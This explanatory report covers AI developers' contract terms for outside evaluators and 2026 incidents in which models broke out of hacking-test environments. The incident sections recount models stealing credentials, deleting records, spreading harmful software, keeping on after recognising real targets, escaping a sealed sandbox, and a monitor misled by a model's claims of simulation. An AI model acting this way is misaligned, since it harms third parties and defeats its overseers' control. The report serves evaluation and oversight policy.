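A Supplier may use its work for research, teaching or academic publication on three conditions. The use must not be commercial, it must not disclose confidential information without advance permission, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing. OpenAI says in the post that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the printed clause does not limit OpenAI to those grounds or set a deadline for its reply.

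A model's release status on the day the tester proposes to publish determines whether it counts as unreleased. Results from a launch version may become easier to publish after the launch. But the definition applies to individual versions of a model, and OpenAI does not release its helpful-only versions. Results from those versions, which are often the best evidence of what a model can do, would remain confidential after the launch.

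The ban on other uses could matter a great deal to a company such as Irregular, whose investors expect it to sell security products to ordinary businesses. If its contract contains this clause, Irregular needs OpenAI's permission to use what it learns from an unreleased OpenAI model in those products. However, OpenAI lists Irregular's GPT-5 assessment, along with reports by METR and Apollo Research, among the work it reviewed and approved for publication.

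The Researcher excerpt is looser in three ways. Confidentiality ends two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes care to keep secret. The tester may publish, without OpenAI's approval, non-commercial research on versions that anyone can use. The tester may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

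### Protecting the tester's own material

Testers also have secrets, such as test questions they do not want developers to train on. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust an evaluation's independence or results when the evaluators' privacy is not protected.

OpenAI has offered some testers "zero-data retention", meaning it does not store what they send to the model. But questions that a tester writes during the engagement may count as Supplier Work Product under the printed clauses, which do not make clear who owns it. The Supplier either keeps the right to use it or gets that right back from OpenAI under a licence, in both cases only for non-commercial purposes. A tester that wanted to sell the same test to Anthropic would need to settle this before signing.

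In addition to banning training, SecureBio withholds the answers to its private questions, a precaution that still works if a developer breaks the contract.

### Payment in cash or credits

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. It pays in cash, free or subsidised use of its models, or both, but it did not publish its rates. It promises never to tie payment to the findings, though a paid tester may still hope for another contract.

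Testers differ in what they accept from developers. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test, takes no money for other engagements, and discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept access and tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for their models) from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

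Credits are worth less to a tester than the same amount of money, because they can't pay a virologist's salary. They are also easier to take away. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls the computers, data, funding and model access that evaluators depend on. It counts a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them.

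Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" should let external evaluators test those models without charge, according to Fortune (2026).

### A problem found two weeks before launch

Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a model on 15 March. On 1 March, an outside tester finds that the model answers some forbidden questions if the user rewords them. The tester reports this to OpenAI and also wants to warn the public.

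| Date | Under the Supplier excerpts | Under the Researcher excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, the day of the discovery | May publish only with OpenAI's written approval | The same |
| 15 March, after repeating the test on the public version | Probably still needs approval | May publish the new result as non-commercial research, but not the earlier one |
| Two years later | The printed text has no time limit | May publish the earlier result, unless it is a trade secret |

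On 1 March the tester can do little except press OpenAI to act. It is not allowed to warn other developers, whose models might have the same weakness. The exception for disclosures required by law does not seem to cover a voluntary warning to a government agency. The printed excerpts do not mention whistleblowing, though some laws protect people who report wrongdoing regardless of their contracts.

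On launch day, the tester opens an ordinary account, asks the same questions and gets the same answers. A Researcher may now publish, but it may not reveal that it found the problem two weeks earlier and told OpenAI. Readers would learn that the model has a weakness but not that the company knew about it at launch, which is the more important fact for anyone judging the company's conduct.

It is unclear whether the Supplier can freely publish the results of repeating its test on the public model on launch day. If the repeated test counts as Work Product, the Supplier needs approval to publish something that any other customer could publish freely. If it does not, OpenAI could still object that the tester knew which questions to ask only because of its confidential work. The Researcher excerpt has an exception that might help, because it exempts information developed by people in the tester's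 organisation who have not had access to OpenAI's secrets. A tester could therefore ask a colleague who had not worked on the unreleased model to test the public one, although a small team may have nobody available.

Testers cannot repeat some findings on the public version. SecureBio's score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the DNA-screening task, for example, came from the helpful-only version. Under the Researcher excerpt, publishing a result like that would need OpenAI's approval until the two years were up. SecureBio published it, so OpenAI either approved it or had agreed to different terms.

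The two-year limit is also unclear. The period runs from the "disclosure" of the information, which makes sense for a document that OpenAI hands over. But OpenAI did not disclose what the tester discovered, so the period might start when the tester got access to the model or when the model gave the answer. OpenAI might also argue that a weakness in its safeguards is a trade secret, since a competitor could learn from it.

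With a two-year wait, a tester who found a fault in GPT-4o in July 2024 could not have published it until July 2026, two months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Historians and courts might still find it useful, but the public could no longer use it to decide whether to trust the model.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

The terms that Anthropic, Google and Meta set for their testers are harder to establish. Most of the evidence comes from METR's work on whether AI agents might act against the company that runs them. The companies may offer different terms to specialists in biology or hacking.

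METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which all three companies and OpenAI took part. From 16 February to 16 March, METR examined the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. The companies gave METR access to internal models, including their written reasoning, and answered a detailed questionnaire. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence to be used in the public version.

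According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the companies did not have to approve the public report itself. They controlled the facts they had supplied, and METR controlled its conclusions. METR stated that, except where noted, it had left out nothing important to those conclusions. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR also removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers have to trust METR that these omissions do not matter.

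More is known about Anthropic's terms. The company gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) published its reviews of two versions with an account of how they differed. To review another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* where its conclusions depended on evidence that readers could not see.

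In March 2026 Anthropic also let a METR employee spend three weeks on site, looking for ways around the software that monitors its internal agents. Anthropic fixed one of the bugs the employee reported in less than 24 hours. But Charnock and colleagues found no sign in METR's public report of a formal procedure for handling serious findings that Anthropic declined to act on.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. He proposed that a developer could remove material from the evaluators' reports if it was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. This power is narrower than the approval clause OpenAI published in 2025,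 though a company could interpret "commercially sensitive" broadly.

It is still unclear what Anthropic's biology contractors may publish, including whether Deloitte could have published its own account of its grading, whose results Anthropic reported in a system card. It is also unclear how Google and Meta pay their specialist testers, how much time they usually give them, and who would pay for any damage the tests caused.

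### Minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations that includes SecureBio, has proposed a standard, AEF-1, for judging whether an outside evaluation was independent. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need to put open-ended questions to a model and, ideally, examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore unexpected results and enough time to be thorough. They should also control the evaluation's scope, methods and presentation of results.

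SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has turned it into working rules. If its access was too limited to judge some aspect of a model, it must say so in its public report. If it removes anything from a report, it must indicate whether the removal materially affects the conclusions. Readers can then treat the rest with caution if it does.

OpenAI's stated policies on methods and access to models meet some of these conditions. But the published clauses do not guarantee a minimum testing period. This may be the most important omission, because Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to test.

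The clearest conflict is over publication. SecureBio does not allow developers to conceal unfavourable findings, while the printed Supplier clause would let OpenAI refuse to approve publication for any reason. Yet SecureBio has tested several OpenAI models. It may have negotiated a narrower clause, or it may have signed the broad one and trusted OpenAI not to misuse it. Publishing the clause it signed would show which it did.

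OpenAI also asks for openness that its own clauses could prevent. In its 2026 playbook on what a good evaluation report contains, it asks evaluators to describe the system they tested, the budget, and the checks they made for errors, subject to security and confidentiality. A tester who followed this advice for an unreleased model would need OpenAI's approval for almost every line. By contrast, the Canadian government's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, makes the greatest possible transparency the default.

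### Does review require a veto?

Developers have good reasons to read a report before the public does, because a careless sentence could reveal how they trained an unreleased model or when they plan to launch it. But they can protect these commercial secrets by removing specific passages. They do not need the power to stop the whole report, because a statement such as "the model gave experts meaningful help" does not reveal how they built the model.

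Information hazards are a stronger reason for caution, since nobody can take back a dangerous detail after publication. In biology, however, the outside tester may be better than the developer at recognising such a detail. SecureBio decides what to withhold by checking whether a detail falls within the topics that models should refuse under its BioTIER test, or by consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. A weakness in a model's safeguards, by contrast, justifies a delay with a fixed end, because the developer can repair it. The tester can wait for the repair before publishing the details, as people who find flaws in ordinary software often do.

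Accuracy is the easiest of the three to deal with. A tester may have used the wrong settings or misunderstood what a filter does, and the developer is well placed to notice. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the developer a limited time to point out errors and publishing any remaining disagreement alongside the findings. Readers can then see the developer's reply if the tester is wrong, whereas a veto would also let the developer block findings that are correct.

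The best argument for letting developers veto publication is that they might otherwise refuse outside testing. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause" under which a developer could block the findings but would have to disclose the assessment's existence, purpose and dates. They accept that this might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but recommend guarantees that a developer cannot block publication. The METR pilot supports their recommendation, since four large developers shared internal evidence without demanding a right to approve the report.

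That example is less decisive for specialist evaluators. In the pilot, METR could reach broad conclusions while the companies held back some of the evidence. In a pre-release biology test, nearly everything the tester knows about the model is non-public, including the test scores, so a right to remove "non-public information" would amount to a veto, even if the contract promised the tester full editorial control. When METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents on site in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. They still published a detailed report, but OpenAI could have removed much of the detail.

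The known removals have been modest. Lucas Sato wrote in a LessWrong comment that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI from its GPT-5 report. He said that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public document not meant as formal oversight. His account is useful because he knew what had been removed, but it cannot show how often a developer has blocked a report altogether, because a tester in that position might not be free to mention it.

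A developer could protect its legitimate interests with a short list of things it may remove, a deadline for removing them, and a requirement that the tester say whether the removals matter. The list should not include scores or overall conclusions. OpenAI could adopt such terms and still protect confidentiality and accuracy, the purposes it has named.

### Legal protection for testers

A tester without a contract is not bound by an approval clause, but it has less legal protection. Developers' terms of service often restrict the questions that a safety test requires. RAND's agent tests, for example, included requests involving a dangerous virus, which a developer could mistake for misuse if it did not know who was asking. Stanford HAI, a university institute, warns that companies block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws.

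One remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or penalise people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute published a proposal under which companies would keep this promise even when the research exposed them to criticism. Researchers would have to respect users' privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business. Stanford HAI wants lawmakers to adopt a safe harbour, and the security company HackerOne has offered the industry a model version, as MSSP Alert reported.

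US law is unclear about testing done without the developer's permission. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that security research has legal protections under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted material. Good-faith AI research done for other purposes may risk liability under that law and under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A biologist who defeats a model's safeguards to measure its knowledge of viruses might struggle to show that this was security research.

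Specialist evaluators with a contract already have permission to test the model, but they need other protections. Charnock and colleagues suggest a clause in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. They also want agreements to preserve whistleblowing rights and to set out what happens if a court demands the tester's records. The scope is hard to define because surprising results often come from unplanned tests. If the clause covers only methods listed in advance, a cautious tester will not try any others.

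A developer's promise also binds only the developer. If a model under test breaks into another company's computers, that company can still sue or go to the police. The excerpts OpenAI published contain no clause on whether the tester or the developer would then have to pay.

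## Break-ins during Irregular's tests, April to September 2026

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the computers of real organisations during hacking tests in environments that Irregular had built. These environments should have been closed off from the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their models had been told in the instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open.

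Two other cases that summer had different causes. OpenAI's models, unlike those in Irregular's tests, had to escape a sealed environment, which they did by exploiting an unknown flaw before they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access for tests in which models exceeded their limits.

### The order of events

Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had started searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The table combines dates from Anthropic, OpenAI, The Next Web (2026) for Meta, and Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) for Google. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) gives the date of Irregular's own post.

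| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed takes place |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three systems |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all its hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations |
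| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |
| 4 August | OpenAI tells the public |
| 6 August | Meta says that its Muse Spark 1.1 model hacked an outside service |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three break-ins |

Anthropic's review began about six months after the first known break-in. A customer found the problem, and only because another company's accident had prompted it to look.

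### What the models did

The incident that Anthropic at first considered the most serious involved Claude Opus 4.7. In four separate runs, the model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account had not mentioned the deletions.

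Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, where it stayed for less than an hour, and fifteen real systems ran it. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

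OpenAI's model also exploited a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way when OpenAI reported this. Meta gave a similar account of its case, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). According to a press report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Google said Gemini ended each of its three intrusions after determining that it had reached a real company.

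The developers and Irregular agree that breaking in was mostly easy. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations affected, and neither had detected the intrusion.

### How a closed test came to be open

Irregular built the environments, and Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic blamed the open connection on "a misunderstanding" with Irregular in one passage and on "a misconfiguration" in others. These are different faults, since a misconfiguration means somebody left on a connection that everyone wanted off, while a misunderstanding means the two companies had different ideas about whether it should be on.

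Irregular gave some support to both explanations. It wrote that internet access had been available unintentionally, but also that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. It promised to agree on each test's setup with customers in future to prevent misunderstandings. The most likely explanation is that some of Irregular's environments could reach the internet, that Anthropic assumed they could not, and that nobody checked whether the prompt matched the network setup. Neither company has published the settings or messages that would confirm this. Meta said Irregular had incorrectly allowed the access.

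The open connection then led to break-ins because of other weaknesses, including the shared name and the trouble that both Opus 4.7 and the research model had reaching their fictional targets, after which they started looking elsewhere. A persistent model that cannot complete a test inside the test environment tends to look outside it. Irregular's post does not mention this problem.

The instructions also left room for error. Irregular said they gave the model the target's name and its address inside the simulated network. Anthropic said the prompts set no limits on where Claude could look. Both statements can be true, because giving a model an address does not forbid it to go elsewhere. The false statement about internet access probably increased the risk, since a model that believes it has a reason to treat every system it can reach as part of the exercise.

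### One scenario or several

Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how many tests went wrong. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single scenario, in which a model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data. It said the later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" from Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July. But Anthropic had reported three incidents in three different scenarios, and only one of them involved a shared name. In its post, Irregular also introduced the scenario as "one evaluation in particular", which implies there were others.

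A spokesperson for Irregular told the BBC that Meta's case was the "exact same" environment issue, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. By September Irregular was saying the same about all four developers' cases. The cases may well share a cause, because one faulty setting can affect many scenarios. Counting by cause makes sense for an engineer repairing the environment, but less sense for the organisations, since several of them suffered break-ins. Alan Woodward told The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident."

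Woodward also complained that an outsider could not prove anything in the post wrong. Irregular did not name the models, date the break-ins or give a total, and used phrases such as "a handful" instead. The UK's AI Security Institute, reporting on its own tests that month, had named the models, counted the events and given the times it detected them.

The shared name shows how little readers can check. Irregular attributed it to human oversight, said the real website was not widely known, and warned that new websites can appear after a test is written. Woodward pointed out that these are three different explanations. If the website already existed when the test was written, Irregular's first check failed, and the same check might fail again when repeated before every run. Either way, the shared name would have done no harm if the network had really been closed.

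Irregular stated in its post that it had ensured the affected third parties were notified, so The Record was wrong to criticize it for not saying whether they had been.

### How rare the break-ins were

Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is a rate of one in 23,501. Irregular reported that incidents occurred in "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations". The two figures are compatible, but they cover different sets of tests. Anthropic counted runs of its own models in hacking tests where the models could have obtained internet access. Irregular presumably counted simulations for all its customers, and it did not say how many there were or which ones it considered advanced.

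The companies may also have counted incidents differently. Anthropic treats the four Opus 4.7 runs as one incident, so its first review found three incidents, or one in 47,002 runs. Irregular's figure is for incidents, but the company doesn't explain whether it would count four such runs as one incident or four.

The break-in rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking tests. The rate among runs where the connection was open and the intended target was out of reach would be more useful, but neither company has published it. If Opus 4.7 had attempted the scenario with the shared name 200 times, for example, its four break-ins would be a rate of one in 50.

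Irregular runs so many simulations that even the first review's rate of one break-in in 23,501 is a concern. At that rate, a round of 3,000 simulations has about a 12 per cent chance of producing at least one break-in, and ten such rounds together have about a 72 per cent chance. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which is only roughly true.

### Who should have noticed

A single attempt to connect to an outside address shows whether a computer can reach the internet. Irregular ran the network, so it was best placed to make that attempt before every test. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called this a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

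Anthropic should have checked as well, because it was making a claim about the network to its own model. It has largely accepted this. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent months strengthening its own security, but that work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests were over.

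Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1 per cent of the 141,006 transcripts, it would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six break-ins. It would have had to review about 15,400 transcripts to have an even chance.

On a network that should have no outside connection, any outside traffic is a warning sign, whatever the model is doing. Irregular's argument that the logs of a hacking test are always full of suspicious activity therefore does not explain why nobody noticed the outside traffic. In Anthropic's cases, the runs with break-ins involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person would usually have had time to respond to an alarm. Irregular's argument would be stronger if the company had allowed some outside traffic on purpose, but then it would have known that the connection was open. Justin Elze of the security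 consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved the problem before it sold its testing services.

Anthropic's later experiments show that reading transcripts can fail too. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a model that reviews records after the event, on the first three incidents it had disclosed. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

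Anthropic could also have warned Irregular sooner. It stopped its own tests on Thursday 23 July, as soon as it found signs of internet access, but didn't notify Irregular until the following Monday. If other developers' models were being tested in the same environments that weekend, they may have had the same open connection. A short message on Thursday would have let Irregular close it while Anthropic worked out the details.

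### When the public found out

Anthropic told the public a week after it began its review. Because it moved so quickly, its first account was incomplete. Its first search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they included the January incident. Publishing early was still right, because the announcement encouraged other developers to search their own records and Anthropic could correct its account later.

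Google knew about its break-ins in July but confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to the report Willison quoted. Google said it had not thought they warranted public disclosure.

Irregular told the affected developers about the break-ins in late July, Constantin reported. On 7 August a spokesperson would not say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). A week later, Irregular wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. A reader of the post would have concluded that only three developers were involved, and would have believed this for another five weeks.

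Irregular may have been unable to name Google if its contract had confidentiality terms as broad as those OpenAI has published. Confidentiality is a weaker reason for withholding the number of break-ins, their dates and the number of organisations affected, because none of these would have revealed anything about how a model works. A total might have shown that a fourth customer was involved, and journalists might then have guessed Google, which Irregular listed as a customer on its website. But withholding the total let the customer with the least interest in disclosure decide when the public would learn the full extent of the problem. A contract could avoid this by letting the tester publish basic facts about any harm to outsiders after a fixed period.

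### Anthropic's second explanation

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the way the tests were run. It said the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation, admitting that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Meanwhile, its researchers had restarted the models from different points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real and assumed it was a permitted target. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue. The research model, which had seemed the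 best behaved in July, kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic concluded that the models themselves interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. It also regretted choosing the version of Mythos 5 that was trained without certain exercises in respecting limits. It had made two versions and chose this one because employees found it more usable.

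The researchers then built a simulated hacking test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The difference between the models is more informative than the rates themselves, which are a poor guide to ordinary use. The test software was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that misbehaved had usually written, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

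These findings weaken one part of Irregular's defence. Irregular wrote that the case of the shared name revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could have exploited such a poorly protected website. That is a reasonable point about ability, but the models did not all behave alike. Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after recognising that the company was real, whereas Google said that Gemini stopped each time, though the circumstances may have differed.

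Irregular remains just as responsible for the connection despite the findings. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### New rules for tests

Irregular disabled the affected test and cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to an unnamed source quoted by Semafor. It also promised to check fictional names before every run, have people review more of the records, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security. It gave no deadlines for these changes, did not say who would be responsible for each, and set no date for the white paper it promised on running such tests safely.

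Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and had resumed them under new rules by 31 August. Testers must cut off internet access by default and confirm that it is off before every evaluation. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins, and make sure the task can be solved. Monitoring software should follow each run as it happens and, if the model leaves its permitted area, alert a person and end the exercise.

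Under the rules, testers should also write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves the connection open by mistake, the first sentence still applies, but the second becomes false and may mislead the model.

Anthropic's first rule would have prevented every break-in described here if testers had followed it. Anthropic has asked testers to commit to its rules and promised more rigorous checks on its vendors, but has not explained what those checks involve. OpenAI's plans were less specific. On 4 August it said it would spend the coming weeks reviewing how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and stopping a test.

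A similar incident happened in October, when agents in an alignment evaluation involving another testing firm, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research institute Epoch AI and impersonated staff. The agents did not reach any private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

### Outside reviews and legal questions

METR argued in the summer that independent researchers should lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted them to establish which models, conditions and safeguards were involved, and to trace the behaviour back to training. Anthropic's September report covers many of these points, though Anthropic was writing about itself, while Irregular's post covers hardly any of them.

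By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents. METR can see transcripts from before and after the break-ins and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, ending in early November unless the two sides extended it.

METR published two other works on Anthropic that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on a report that Anthropic had written. A larger study, published on 5 November, examined how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and was separate from the hacking investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the break-ins by that date.

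Even a thorough METR report may not establish who left the connection on or how many models used it. The access that Anthropic describes covers its own transcripts and employees, but an investigator would also need Irregular's network settings and its records for other customers.

US politicians took up the wider subject of AI agents that attack real systems. METR's president testified on 30 September at a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI" (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Members of both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down, limit or suspend their models, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. That ability would have made little difference in Irregular's tests, because nobody knew about the break-ins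 while they were happening.

The Record said the break-ins might raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer when Martin asked whether the police had contacted them or whether any victims were considering legal action. A victim that wanted to sue might have trouble deciding whom to blame. Irregular acknowledged that models from several customers were involved in the case of the shared name, so competing developers' models may have attacked the same small website through a connection that none of those developers controlled.

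## How far evaluators depend on the developers they test

Outsiders cannot tell whether Irregular left Google out of its account of the break-ins because of its contract or to keep a customer happy. Similar doubts apply to any specialist evaluator that works closely with developers.

An evaluator can depend on a developer in four ways. It needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, it may get part of its income from the developer's fees, it may need the developer's approval to publish, and its donors may have ties to the developer. An evaluator can avoid one kind of dependence and still have the others. METR, for example, is funded by donations and doesn't charge developers for its risk assessments, but it still needs them to provide the models.

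### Access to unreleased models

Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is the hardest kind to end, because donors cannot buy that access for them. If a developer stops inviting an evaluator to test its models before release, the evaluator can still test the public version, as RAND does, but its results come too late to affect the launch.

Developers also set the terms of access. The head of SecureBio's pathogen-detection team, who plays no part in its model tests, discussed this with critics online in 2026. His impression was that developers often allow little time for testing because they want to launch quickly, or provide only a version of the model with its safeguards on. He worried less about developers paying evaluators than about developers choosing them, since an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to write favorably even if the developer makes no threat.

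SecureBio asks developers for versions of their models without filters or safety training, and it states in its reports which versions it received. This lets readers judge how much a test could show, but it does not oblige developers to provide anything.

OpenAI's treatment of SecureBio in 2026 is mildly reassuring. After SecureBio publicly criticised GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI gave it better access to the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, including a helpful-only version. But OpenAI may simply have wanted test results unaffected by refusals, and other developers may behave differently.

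### Fees and repeat business

Developers usually pay for the tests that SecureBio runs on their models, according to the head of the detection team. OpenAI paid for the GPT-5.5 assessment. Mueller and Donoughe write that developers also buy quality control for evaluations and measurements of how well human experts do on them, and that several leading developers license SecureBio's tests.

Licences bring in steadier income than single assessments, but they also give a developer more money to withdraw. Suppose a developer pays $200,000 for a pre-release assessment and $600,000 a year for licences. An unwelcome assessment puts both payments at risk, and an evaluator that could afford to lose the assessment fee might not survive losing both.

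Financial auditors have faced the same problem. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They add that assessors may own shares in a developer, especially if they used to work there, or may hope to work there later. They write that, according to studies of financial auditing, such incentives bias findings in management's favour.

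The comparison with company auditors fits public reports better than private ones. A company committing fraud does not want its auditor to find out, but a developer usually wants to know whether its model could help someone build a weapon, because its safety policy depends on the answer. The developer therefore gains from an accurate private report and a flattering public one. If fees influence an evaluator, they are more likely to affect what it emphasises to the public than the scores it gives the developer.

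Evaluators have different rules about taking money from the developers they test. SecureBio accepts fees as long as they do not depend on the results, and it does not let developers have organisational or financial control over its work. Its published principles set no limit on how much of its income may come from one developer, though it also has a fuller conflict-of-interest policy. Apollo Research argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and generally asks for market rates. But it refuses other grants or investments from organisations it tests, and it takes staff off a test if they have a financial interest in the developer.

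### Control over publication

OpenAI's published contract excerpts let it approve what a tester publishes about an unreleased model. Even without censoring a tester, a developer can soften findings in the system card, which it writes and where many readers will look first. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and Sol both left out safeguard weaknesses that SecureBio described in its own reports. Publishing separately is a good defence against this, as long as the developer keeps approving publication.

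Funders can control publication too. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* announced that a review by an "independent advisory board", on which the association had a seat, would determine whether and when the results of Active Site's laboratory trial were published. A review made sense because the findings could have been an information hazard. The trial's null result was released, but that does not show what the board would have done with an alarming one.

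### Funders with ties to developers

SecureBio has two divisions, one that tests AI models and one that looks for new pathogens. Together they draw on money from many places.

| Source | What it pays for | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Assessments, quality control and licences | SecureBio tests their models |
| Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund | The Virology Capabilities Test, and work on AI agents and operational security | Developers belong to the Forum and gave money to the fund |
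| Coefficient Giving | Multi-year support for the AI team, and grants for pathogen detection | A grant-maker, not a developer |
| US and EU public bodies | Biological tests and research | Governments buy, promote and regulate AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | Pathogen detection only | Owns part of OpenAI |

Mueller and Donoughe give no amounts for the AI team's income, so their review does not show how much of it depends on developers.

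The AI Safety Fund raised more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In one round, eleven organisations, including SecureBio, Apollo Research and Faculty AI, received a total of more than $5 million after competing with over 100 proposals. Apollo's grant seems to conflict with its rule against other grants from organisations it tests. Apollo may regard a shared fund as separate from the companies that pay into it, or it may have adopted the rule later.

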